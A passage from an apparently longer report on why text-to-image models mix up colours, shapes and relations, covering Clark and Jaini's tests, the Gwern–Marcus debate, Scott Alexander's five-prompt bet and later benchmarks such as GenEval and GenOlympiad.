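An error in a generated picture, such as the wrong cube on top, doesn't show whether the system misinterpreted the prompt or interpreted it correctly and drew it badly. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, avoided this problem by having image models choose between captions for an existing picture.

Suppose the picture shows a yellow sphere and a grey cube. The program adds noise to it and has the diffusion model estimate the clean picture twice, once with the prompt "a yellow sphere and a grey cube" and once with the colours swapped. If the model binds colours to shapes, the right prompt should help it more. The program measures the error for each prompt y as

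error(y) = average of exp(−7t) · ‖x − x̂(y, t)‖²

Here x is the real picture, x̂ is the model's estimate, and t is the amount of noise, from 0 to 1. The factor exp(−7t) makes very noisy attempts count less. The program repeats this many times, using the same noise for both prompts, and picks the prompt with the lower error.

Clark and Jaini tested Imagen, Stable Diffusion and CLIP on computer-generated pictures of two objects with different shapes. Each task had 1,000 examples with two possible answers, so a model that guessed would nearly always score between 46% and 54%.

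| Task | Imagen | Stable Diffusion | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which shape is in the picture? | 85% | 91% | 91% |
| Which colour is in the picture? | 96% | 85% | 94% |
| Both objects: shape and colour | 100% | 85% | 54% |
| Both objects: shape and size | 99% | 63% | 52% |
| Both objects: colour and size | 86% | 59% | 48% |
| Both objects: shape and position | 74% | 49% | 50% |
| Both objects: colour and position | 72% | 53% | 49% |
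| Both objects: size and position | 69% | 54% | 51% |
| One object: what colour is the sphere? | 73% | 59% | 53% |
| One object: what shape is the yellow thing? | 66% | 65% | 52% |

CLIP recognised colours and shapes very well, but it was no better than chance at matching each colour to its shape. Imagen got every example right when the caption described the shape and colour of both objects. Stable Diffusion could match colours with shapes but not with positions.

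The original cube prompt is closest to the task with colour and position, because its two objects have the same shape and only their places tell them apart. Imagen scored 72% on that task, so its perfect score for shape and colour doesn't show that it had solved binding in general.

Captions that mentioned only one object were much harder. Besides the two tasks at the bottom of the table, Clark and Jaini ran ten more such tasks involving size or position, and all three models scored between 48% and 54% on every one. They noticed that Imagen often chose the colour of the larger object. If the picture contained a small yellow sphere and a large grey cube, Imagen might prefer "a grey sphere". They suspected that when a picture is mostly noise, mentioning grey helps the model because a large part of the underlying image is grey, even if the prompt attaches the colour to the wrong shape. When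 the captions describe both objects, the correct and incorrect ones mention the same colours, so this bias disappears.

Passing this kind of test is also easier than drawing the scene. In the made-up example of the horse and the astronaut, the plain prompt puts the horse on top in about 9% of pictures, and the reverse prompt would do so in about 0.1%. A picture with the horse on top would therefore be about 90 times as likely under the plain prompt as under the reverse, and the model would match it to the correct prompt. But when drawing from that same prompt, the model would still get the scene wrong about nine times out of ten. So Clark and Jaini's method can show that word order makes some difference to a model, but not that it makes enough difference to overcome a strong tendency to draw the usual arrangement.

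The three models differ in size, training data and image resolution, so we can't tell from the results which part of Imagen made it perform better.

### Words and regions of the picture

Both Clark and Jaini and Yuksekgonul and colleagues thought that Imagen's advantage might come partly from its text encoder, T5-XXL. Google's own comparison of text encoders supports this. But Stable Diffusion complicates the explanation, because it uses a text encoder from CLIP and still scored 85% on shape and colour, where CLIP scored 54%.

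The difference may lie in what each system does with the encoder's output. CLIP processes the picture and the caption separately, reduces each to one embedding, and then compares the two. Stable Diffusion keeps an embedding for every token and uses cross-attention, as Imagen does. In the part of the picture where the model is drawing the sphere, cross-attention can give extra weight to the embedding for "sphere", which may carry some information about the preceding word, "yellow". Apparently CLIP's text encoder keeps some information about binding in its token embeddings, but CLIP loses it either when reducing the caption to one embedding or when processing the picture.

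In separate tests on Imagen, Google found that merging the token embeddings from its text encoder, T5-XXL, into one made the pictures noticeably worse. Reducing a prompt to a single embedding can therefore hurt image quality even when the text encoder is a large language model.

Attention makes correct binding possible but doesn't guarantee it. The part of the picture that becomes the sphere can also give weight to "grey", and only training discourages this. Imagen's bias toward the larger object's colour shows that training doesn't always discourage it enough. The three other models in the study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues also have layers where words and parts of the picture interact. They all beat CLIP on properties, with scores of 73%, 87% and 88%, but one scored only 25% on relations, and BLIP scored only 56% on verbs. Those models differ from CLIP in other ways too, but the results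 suggest that matching properties to objects, such as "open" to a door, is easier than working out relations, such as who is eating whom.

### Two diagnoses from 2022

Gwern and Marcus both thought that DALL-E 2 could draw the objects well and that the errors arose when it translated the sentence into a picture. They disagreed about whether developers could fix this by improving its existing components.

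Gwern blamed CLIP, which he said gave the decoder "the wrong blueprint" that nothing later in the process could correct. He suggested that OpenAI could help users right away by letting them use GLIDE instead. His longer-term remedy was to replace CLIP with an existing language model, which required no new kind of architecture. He also thought that image models would keep improving with more computation, since he knew of no important field of deep learning where the gains from scale had run out. However, he admitted that he knew of only one older study of how diffusion models scale.

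Marcus blamed the errors on the fact that all the systems received a prompt as a string of words and had no step for working out its grammatical structure. A linguist would analyse the cube prompt as a tree in which "red" belongs with the first "cube", "blue" belongs with the second, and "on top of a blue cube" is a unit that describes the red one. Because the models lacked this analysis, he thought it was "wishful thinking" to expect them to be fully sensitive to the way structure affects meaning, and he saw no reason to believe that Imagen differed from DALL-E 2 in any way that mattered.

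A few weeks later, Marcus and the linguist Elliot Murphy wrote in *Three ideas from linguistics that everyone in AI should know* that DALL-E got the order of the two cubes wrong "as likely as not". A system that ignored word order would do the same, but they gave no counts. They thought a good language system almost certainly needs to learn from large amounts of data, but they wanted a new kind of machine learning, designed to connect hierarchically structured sentences with meanings.

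If Gwern is right, binding should improve when developers remove the CLIP embedding, use a better text encoder, or supply the missing training examples. The evidence so far supports all three predictions, to varying degrees. GLIDE handled the cubes better than DALL-E 2. Imagen, which has a much larger text encoder and no CLIP, beat both on colours and did far better than CLIP in Clark and Jaini's tests. Retraining CLIP with harder captions also helped. None of these changes added a step for analysing grammar, which counts against Marcus's claim that Imagen did not differ in any important way.

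The reconstructions are a problem for Marcus's explanation too. DALL-E 2 mixed up colours even when it started from a picture, with no grammar to misread, so at least some of its errors must have a cause other than the one he named.

Marcus's diagnosis predicts that systems without CLIP embeddings will make the same kinds of mistake, and they did. Parti mixed up the features of a cat and a dog even at 20 billion parameters, and Imagen failed with the horse and the astronaut. On the DrawBench prompts from Marcus and his colleagues, Google's raters thought that Imagen matched the captions slightly less well than DALL-E 2, despite Imagen's better text encoder. His diagnosis also predicts that a system will do worse when it has to rely on sentence structure than when familiar combinations help it, which fits the results for *touching* in Conwell and Ullman's study.

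The argument from the missing step is weaker than these observations. A network can learn to use grammatical structure without a separate component for it, just as it can learn to recognise edges in a picture without a programmer writing an edge detector. Imagen's text encoder also receives a string of words, and Imagen matched colours with shapes in 1,000 examples out of 1,000. Marcus could fairly reply that these were very simple scenes and that he was talking about full sensitivity to structure, but that makes his claim hard to refute, because a single failure on any sentence would confirm it. Gwern's claim is also hard to refute, because he didn't say how large a model would have to be, so someone can always answer a failure by asking for a bigger one.

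Gwern's and Marcus's forecasts differ most clearly for unfamiliar combinations of objects and relations. Gwern's view implies that errors on these should keep falling as developers improve the text encoder and the data and increase the scale. Marcus's view implies that the errors may fall but should level off well above zero, even after familiar scenes have become easy. Imagen's 72% for colour and position, in a test with only two objects, is consistent with both views.

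## What did the three-year bet on five difficult prompts settle?

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and a commenter called Vitor bet $100 on whether an image model could draw at least three of five difficult scenes by 1 June 2025. The bet set a date for when the binding errors should be gone, which neither Gwern nor Marcus had done. Alexander won, but it took much longer than he had first expected, and he wrongly declared victory once before then.

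### The terms

Alexander had been trying to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, which kept mixing up the parts of his prompts. He guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of this, perhaps within a few months. Vitor thought the errors had a more basic cause, because understanding a sentence requires an internal model of the world and systems like DALL-E had none. He thought language models had the same flaw and did well only when a request left plenty of room for interpretation. In *My Bet*, Alexander quotes him as saying that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general AI.

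Alexander first offered to bet on a single prompt. Vitor wanted several, in different styles, and they settled on these five:

- stained glass: a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth
- oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art: a child riding through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
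- pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Most of these prompts combine things in unusual ways. Usually people rather than animals wear lipstick and top hats, a llama's bell hangs from its neck, and basketballs are orange. As with the horse and the astronaut, a model that defaults to the usual combination will get the scene wrong.

The model would make ten images for each prompt, and a prompt succeeded if at least one image was correct "in every particular". Alexander could choose the model. Gwern would judge any disagreement, although he had argued that spring that a better language model would fix DALL-E 2's errors. The loser would pay $100. Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters to AI developers, later gave the stake as $3,000, but $100 is the amount in the published terms and the amount Alexander asked Vitor for at the end.

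The bet was easier to win than it sounds because the model got ten tries at each prompt. If each image has a 1-in-15 chance of being right, a set of ten has about an even chance of including a correct one. A model with an even chance on each prompt also has an even chance of getting at least three of the five right, which was enough to win.

### Why Alexander expected bigger models to fix the errors

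Alexander based his argument on language models. In January 2020 Marcus had published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, got wrong. For example, GPT-2 continued "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". Alexander gave nine of the prompts to the newest version of GPT-3 and counted between five and seven sensible answers, depending on how strict he was. He also tried a similar example of his own each time, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's. He then scored the newer version 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that Marcus and Davis had used against the original GPT-3.

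He inferred from this a pattern in which critics list a model's failures and a bigger model of much the same kind fixes them within a year or two. He therefore expected a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" to solve all of DALL-E 2's problems. He called this reasoning dumb pattern-matching and stressed that it didn't prove Marcus wrong about what such systems lack.

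Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right. He thought the important question was whether the same general kinds of failure persisted, regardless of how newer models handled the particular sentences he had published. Davis objected that Alexander's scoring retested only prompts the old version had failed, so he couldn't have noticed if the new version had got worse at others.

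Testing a new version only on the questions an earlier one failed can make it look better than it is. If two versions each get a random 60 out of 100 questions right, the second will correctly answer about 24 of the 40 that the first one failed, which looks like a large improvement, but it will also fail about 24 of the 60 that the first one got right. When Davis ran the full set of questions from his and Marcus's article, he found a far more modest improvement than he and Marcus might have expected, with some backsliding.

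Marcus then offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis, given access to GPT-4, would find lots of reasoning failures within a day. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined because he expected them to find lots too. He disputed that such failures show where progress will stop. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, GPT-3 about a hundred billion, and the human brain, by an estimate he called irresponsible, a hundred trillion. He argued that if a network a thousand times smaller than the brain reasons noticeably better than one a hundred thousand times smaller, its remaining mistakes are weak evidence about what a brain-sized network would do. He had also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old. She scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she lacked an essential part of a mind. Still, he was "close to 50-50" on whether a world model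 would emerge from scale.

Alexander gave a 40% chance that general AI would arrive without another paradigm shift, and so a 60% chance that it would need one. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the chance of needing one at 90%. He also gave an 80% chance that general AI would need symbol manipulation, meaning explicit rules and propositions like those in older AI programs, and listed Alexander's figure as 34%. That slightly misreads Alexander, who gave a 90% chance that general AI would descend from deep learning and a 66% chance that it would do so without deliberately added symbolic parts. The 34% therefore combines a 24% chance of a descendant with such parts and a 10% chance of something else altogether.

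Whether a model can draw a raven with a key in its mouth has little bearing on those probabilities. Someone who was 90% sure that AI needed a new paradigm could still have expected a model to draw three of the five scenes by 2025, and Marcus never bet that it wouldn't.

### Three years of scoring

Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reviews the main attempts:

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
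|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5, then 1 of 5 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

Three months into the bet, a reader who worked at Google got permission to run the prompts on the company's unreleased models. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander gave Imagen three passes, for the cat, the llama and the basketball. He gave Parti two, because its third correct scene came in the eleventh image, one too late to count. He gave Stable Diffusion none. Imagen would not draw people, so he replaced them with robots in the prompts. He later wrote that he and Vitor had agreed on this, but in *Open Thread 390* he accepted Vitor's complaint that Alexander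 had changed the terms and announced his victory without consulting him.

Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge Imagen's pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the best llama, since the object near its tail looked more like a globe than a bell. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Surge AI therefore accepted only the cat picture. It also showed some of the pictures to people who had not seen the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. This is a useful check because someone who expects a bell in a picture may mistake another round object for one. In the published guesses, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. Alexander withdrew his claim.

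Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, also objected that Alexander had used five questions of his own instead of Winoground, allowed ten tries at each, and celebrated the best result from several models. Marcus compared three passes out of five to tossing a coin five times, which proves nothing about the coin. The comparison is too harsh, because a coin lands heads half the time, while a weak model rarely draws a fox in lipstick by accident. If 1% of a model's images were right, then with ten tries at each prompt it would pass three or more prompts less than 1% of the time, and at least one of four such models would do so about 3% of the time. Three real passes would have been decent evidence that Imagen had improved on DALL-E 2, but two of the three were doubtful.

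In *Open Thread 242*, Alexander denied that Google had misled him and said he had only ever claimed there was "some evidence" that ordinary progress and scale would improve compositionality. He conceded that Marcus had made sensible points about how sure anyone should be after five examples.

That December, Metaculus opened a question on whether an image model would win the bet in 2023, as judged by Surge AI's Edwin Chen. The question page, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), shows a community prediction of 90% from 85 forecasters. Alexander gives 62% for the prediction markets without naming them, so his figure may come from a different site or date. Both figures put the chance of a win above 50%, but the question resolved No.

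*DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reports the test that decided the bet. Five raters judged ten images per prompt from each model. None of Midjourney's 50 images passed. DALL-E 3 got the cat right nine times out of ten and the farmer twice, but none of its images of the other three scenes passed. Two of its fox images came close. In one, the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but people who described the picture without seeing the prompt saw a cherry or a tongue at the fox's mouth. Some traders were furious with Chen, but the terms required every detail to be right.

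DALL-E 3 drew 11 correct images out of 50, or 22%, and lost, although three correct images could have won if each had been for a different prompt. With a 22% chance of drawing each image correctly on every prompt, it would have passed at least three prompts more than 99% of the time. Its successes were concentrated on one easy scene, so the bet revealed a weakness that the average would have hidden. The loss was also a setback for Alexander's June 2022 forecast, in which he expected DALL-E 3 to solve everything.

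Forecasts made at 90% should be wrong one time in ten, so this miss alone doesn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated. But progress on these prompts, as Chen judged it, was slower than most of the forecasters expected.

Google's Imagen 3 may have met the terms of the bet in late 2024. One user claimed that Imagen had passed in September but did not publish the pictures. In December, another user counted four passes for Imagen 3, which failed only the raven prompt. Alexander looked at a set of pictures from that month and counted three, because he saw no lipstick on the fox. Three would have been enough to win, but he couldn't reach Chen for a ruling and decided to let the bet run its full length.

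On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts on GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model, and Alexander counted five passes out of five, all on the first try. A model that drew each scene correctly only half the time would get all five on the first try about 3% of the time, so GPT-4o had done much better than the bet required. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Surge's raters did not judge this final set, but Vitor conceded.

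Alexander wrongly dates GPT-4o's release to May 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) is dated 25 March 2025. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, recalls that OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024 with examples of its image output, but took more than ten months to release that feature. A model that could win the bet was therefore available about 33 months after the bet began. That was sooner than Vitor expected, but much later than the few months Alexander first suggested, and more than a year after the deadline that Metaculus forecasters thought a model would probably meet.

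### Did GPT-4o master compositionality?

The bet was a good test of a prediction with a deadline. Alexander and Vitor fixed the prompts, the number of tries, the deadline and the judge in advance, and these rules eventually overrode Alexander's premature claim to have won. But his victory post describes it as a bet that AI would "master image compositionality", which is a much bigger achievement than drawing three scenes out of five.

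The next day, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2, but denied that this amounted to mastery. He asked GPT-4o to line up five characters on a stage in a given order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a wheelless bicycle. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus said he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour.

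He also suspected contamination, meaning that the training data included the five prompts or examples made to resemble them. The prompts had been public for three years, and developers can fix a known failure without fixing the general problem. In his view, GPT-4o did well on prompts that people had already discussed and worse on new ones.

But Marcus's new prompts were also harder. Suppose a model gets each detail of a scene right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will get a prompt with four details right about 66% of the time, and one with ten details about 35% of the time. Four attempts at the longer prompt would all fail about 18% of the time, even if the model had never seen either prompt. Testing for contamination would require comparing the old prompts with new ones of the same length and oddness. Alexander answered that GPT-4o easily succeeded on other prompts of about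 the same difficulty, and pointed to an example. Marcus's article contains another, in which GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. A couple of successes don't rule out contamination, but they make it unlikely that GPT-4o had simply memorised the answers.

Alexander had already described, in the victory post, a prompt that GPT-4o couldn't get quite right. He asked for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on the fox's shoulder with a key in its mouth. A competent person could work through this prompt, or a much longer one, item by item.

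He compared the model to someone trying to remember a long request after hearing it once. He admitted that he couldn't prove this, and that the comparison is awkward because the model has access to the prompt the whole time. He expected the problem to go away when models could draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue. That ability might emerge from more training, or developers might have to add it. If they have to add it, his position moves somewhat closer to Marcus's, because size alone will not have removed the error.

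The bet couldn't test Alexander's view that bigger models fix errors, because its terms did not restrict how a model might improve. OpenAI described GPT-4o's image generator as part of a multimodal language model, so it was more than an enlarged DALL-E 2. A win for GPT-4o is consistent with Alexander's view, but also with the view that DALL-E 2 needed a different design.

The result also doesn't settle Vitor's claim that truly solving the problem was AI-complete. Neither Alexander nor Marcus thought GPT-4o was a general AI, so either drawing such scenes is easier than Vitor believed, or five scenes were too few to show that the problem had truly been solved. Marcus's counterexamples support the second explanation but can't rule out the first.

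Marcus ended by predicting that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limitations inherent in large language models, and invited Alexander to bet on it. The prediction sets no limit on how complicated a prompt may be or how long the search may take, and the person searching can choose prompts after seeing what the model does badly. If someone tried 60 prompts on a model that was right 90% of the time, they would find about six failures, the number Marcus found in 2025. A model with the same success rate on Alexander's five prompts would almost certainly win the original bet.

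So Alexander's win and Marcus's prediction are compatible. A test to distinguish their views would need new prompts, written to fixed rules after the model's release, and would have to count every image. Failures confined to very long prompts would fit Alexander's comparison with memory, while Marcus would have the better explanation if the model still failed on short prompts whenever the combination was unfamiliar.

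## Have later image models overcome these failures, and by what means?

Later models have mostly overcome the simplest failures, such as giving each of two objects the other's colour. They still do badly on prompts that combine several counts and relations. Developers improved the training captions, used stronger language models and added steps before and after drawing. Most of this fits Gwern's diagnosis from 2022 better than Marcus's. But some of the best recent scores come from having a language model write a program that draws the picture, and Marcus could fairly claim that method as support for his diagnosis.

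### DALL-E 3 on the prompts from 2022

In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated Conwell and Ullman's experiment to test DALL-E 3, which OpenAI had released in 2023. They started from the same 75 prompts but had to reword 25 because words such as "kicking" and "hitting" broke the model's usage rules. They also stopped GPT-4 from expanding the prompts, as it sometimes does before DALL-E 3 draws them, so the results reflect the image model alone. People saw ten pictures for each prompt and selected every one that matched.

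Agreement rose for every relation tested. For *on*, *in* and *near*, it was above 80%, compared with below 40% for DALL-E 2. The two studies used different raters and partly different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The team then reversed 30 of the prompts, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Agreement fell significantly, even with a style setting that the team had found worked better for reversed prompts. The drop was largest for *on*, *in* and *chasing*, and there was hardly any for *near*, *touching* and *helping*. *Near* and *touching* mean the same thing in both directions, so a system could ignore word order and still get them right. DALL-E 3 therefore had the most trouble with relations where word order matters, as Marcus would have expected.

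Fu and colleagues thought the reversed scenes were harder because they were rarer in the training data. To check, they used GPT-3 to estimate how likely each sentence was and compared the estimates with the raters' agreement. The correlation was 0.09, so the estimates account for less than 1% of the variation in agreement. Either GPT-3's estimates poorly reflect what was in DALL-E 3's training pictures, or rarity explains little of the differences between pictures.

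Another 60 prompts joined three things by two relations, as in "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder". Agreement was fairly high for a few combinations but low for most. Some drop is expected because both relations have to be right. The scores would show a special difficulty with combining relations only if they fell below the product of the two separate success rates.

### Recognising a relation without drawing it

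Fu and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text, so they don't need to draw. In one test, the model received nine photographs labelled positive or negative and had to classify a tenth. The positive examples might show someone riding a bicycle, and the negative ones someone with a bicycle but not riding it. Two versions of GPT-4 did better than the best earlier program built for this test, but clearly worse than people. Fu and colleagues swapped the labels for one version and it did just as well, so it had probably not memorised the answers.

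A harder test used abstract shapes, so the models could not rely on familiar scenes. They saw up to nine examples and had to work out the rule, such as that the shapes are mirror images of each other. All five models did worse than people. With six shapes in a picture, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than chance. People also did worse with more shapes. The comparison is not exact, because people received feedback after every answer.

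Fu and colleagues concluded that the main problem may be keeping several objects apart, rather than understanding relations. They cite a study in which vision-language models solved visual analogies when given the objects separately, but not reliably when the objects were together in one picture. They suggest a network that keeps a separate representation for each object. That would be a new design, as Marcus wanted, but it would change how the model processes pictures rather than add a step for analysing grammar. The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores do not describe the systems of late 2026.

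### The first GenEval and its grader

Many papers on image models since 2023 report a score on GenEval, a set of 553 short prompts. The prompts test single objects, pairs of objects, colours, counts from two to four, positions, and pairs in which each object has its own colour. An object detector finds the objects in each picture, and CLIP identifies their colours. In 2023 Stable Diffusion XL scored 98% on single objects, but only 23% on pairs with specified colours and 15% on positions, according to a table in *DraCo* (2025).

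In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgments of pictures from eight models to see how far the field had come. They also wrote a harder set of prompts. The table gives results for seven of the models without prompt rewriting, and its last three columns show human judgments.

| Model | GenEval, automatic grader | GenEval, people | GenEval 2, single elements | GenEval 2, whole prompts |
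|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | 33.7% | 2.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 45.3% | 4.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 67.8% | 14.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 67.0% | 15.3% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 71.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 82.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 84.4% | 31.0% |

The best models have almost no room left to improve on the first GenEval, as scored by humans. When a language model expanded the prompts first, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image reached 96.7%, and the four newest models all scored at least 94.8%.

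The automatic grader hid this by underrating Gemini by 17.7 points and ranking it below Bagel, although people ranked Gemini first. The grader's object detector was trained on COCO photographs, where dining tables usually appear from above and surrounded by chairs or people. It labeled a modern model's picture of a dining table as a bench. The grader had agreed well with people when GenEval came out, but its detector stayed the same as the generated pictures changed, a problem Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift.

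*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering image models, used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 of its pictures that GenEval's grader had failed. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them. This result is consistent with the human study, although GPT-5.5 is also an automatic judge and the check could not find pictures that the old grader had wrongly passed.

T2I-CompBench, another set from 2023, tests binding, spatial relations and counting. Kamath and colleagues object that some of its machine-written prompts are too vague to grade, such as one about the flavours of an aged wine that "tantalized the palate". *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that such benchmarks usually publish only averages. An average can hide a model's failures, as DALL-E 3's loss in the bet showed.

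### Longer prompts

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten elements (objects, properties, counts or relations). One of the longest prompts is for seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. With rewritten prompts, Qwen-Image had the best score. It got 85.3% of elements right, but only 35.8% of its pictures were right in every element.

Much of that gap arises because a single wrong element makes the whole prompt count as a failure. If each element had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, a model would get about 38% of these prompts completely right, close to what Qwen-Image achieved. But the longest prompts seem to be harder than this implies. The calculation gives 20% for prompts with ten elements, whereas Kamath and colleagues found that the newest models averaged close to zero on the most complex prompts.

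A likely reason is that long prompts contain more of the elements that models get wrong. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time. The newest models also had trouble with counts and verbs such as "chasing", and many errors in colour or material came from giving one object a property that belonged to another. *TIFA* (2023), which introduced an earlier grading method, had reported similar weaknesses. Models then drew common objects and colours well but had trouble with several objects at once, spatial relations and who was doing what. Error rates fell a long way in under three years, but the types of error remained much the same.

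### The newest scores

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) reports results for more than 20 recent models on 801 prompts chosen for their difficulty. One prompt is for a picture of 23 dice that add up to 131, and another is for a compass whose needle points toward the setting sun. The strict score is the percentage of pictures that meet every hard condition.

| System | All prompts | Quantities and precision | Space and 3D | Unusual scenes | Unstated calculations |
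|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 23.9 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 27.8 | 38.1 |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 10.2 | 5.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI) | 14.9 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 23.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 24.3 | 12.5 | 33.0 | 55.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 40.5 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 38.4 | 58.4 |

GPT-Image-2 is the model in ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI's successive models have improved on these prompts. GPT-Image-1, which developers could use from April 2025, scored 5.2, and GPT-Image-2.5, released in September 2026, scored 14.9. Google's original Nano Banana, also called Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, scored only 5.5, although people had marked it 96.7% correct on the first GenEval. We therefore learn little about a model from a percentage unless we know how hard the prompts were.

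Hu and colleagues also found that a vision-language model grades pictures poorly if it only answers questions about them. On 117 hard questions, it agreed with people 68.4% of the time. When it first marked the relevant objects so that a program could count or measure them, agreement rose to 91.5%. If the marking failed, the researchers left the prompt out of the score. This happened more often with weaker models, so their scores may be slightly too high.

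Small differences between models on any of these tests mean little. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that using one picture per prompt adds random noise of about 1.3 points to one model's score and 2.4 points to another's. Kamath and colleagues note that papers using GenEval usually claim gains of two or three points. Contamination is also a problem with public prompts, so *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) generates new ones.

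### Labels, watches and horses

Critics' own examples are less systematic than these benchmarks, but they show what the errors look like. In *Image generation* (2025), Marcus tried Google's Imagen 4. He found it much better at lettering than the original Imagen, but all four of its attempts at a horse riding an astronaut were wrong. It came close on the DeWeese lab's stack of coloured blocks, but again mixed up their properties. It also drew watches badly unless the time was 10:10, the usual time in advertisements, so as with the horse, it favoured the familiar arrangement over the requested one.

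When Marcus asked for a bicycle with its parts labelled, the picture had many wrong labels and a seat that floated above the frame. One reader joked about the "pajutpiend" and the "isteeriest". Part labels are difficult because each one has to be the right word, correctly spelled, and attached to the right part. Only attaching labels to the right parts is a binding problem, so nonsense labels are weaker evidence about binding than a "pedal" label that points to the handlebars.

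Marcus acknowledged that other models did better on some of his old examples. He then asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, and it drew the tree growing out of the monkey. ChatGPT wrote that it had made a mistake, but its corrected picture had the same mistake.

By April 2026 an image model could draw a harder version of his most famous prompt. Willison (2026) shows a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. All three relations are right. The model also added, unprompted, a road sign that reads "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". One picture doesn't give a success rate, and OpenAI has had years to train for the horse and astronaut prompt. But the training data is unlikely to have contained this full combination.

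Google still warns in its documentation that Nano Banana 2.1 can put objects in the wrong place, according to Finance.ua's *Google выпустила новую модель генерации изображений Nano Banana 2.1*. OpenAI claims in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that its September model is better at understanding complex visual instructions, but gives no benchmark scores.

### Better captions and better text encoders

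OpenAI called its 2023 paper on DALL-E 3 *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*. A web caption such as "my new desk toy" under a photograph of two cubes teaches a model nothing about their colours or positions. If a program writes a new caption that records which cube is red and which is on top, training rewards the model for using that information to predict the picture. This improves the training data rather than the model's design, and it supplies the kind of example that Gwern said was missing from CLIP's training. Fu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because DALL-E 3 improved even without rewritten prompts. Their experiment can't measure how much the captions contributed, though, because OpenAI also changed other things between the two models.

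Developers also stopped relying on CLIP alone to process the prompt. CLIP accepts only 77 tokens, so the end of a long description is cut off. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 still use CLIP, but alongside T5, the language model that Google had used in Imagen. Other systems use a language model instead of CLIP. Gwern proposed this remedy in 2022. The change replaces one existing component with another and usually also increases scale.

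Removing CLIP does not guarantee a better result. With rewritten prompts, FLUX.1-dev, which uses CLIP, got 29.5% of GenEval 2's prompts completely right, while Bagel, which is built around a language model, got 22.3%. Kamath and colleagues found that the text CLIP cut from FLUX's prompts was mostly about style.

### Drawing inside a multimodal model

The leading companies have since built image generation into larger multimodal models. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* describes the Nano Banana models as "built on Gemini". OpenAI calls the system behind ChatGPT Images 2.0 a "general model" or "GPT for images", according to index.vn's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with thinking mode enabling real-time web search*. This integration lets the image generator use what the larger model has learned about language and the world.

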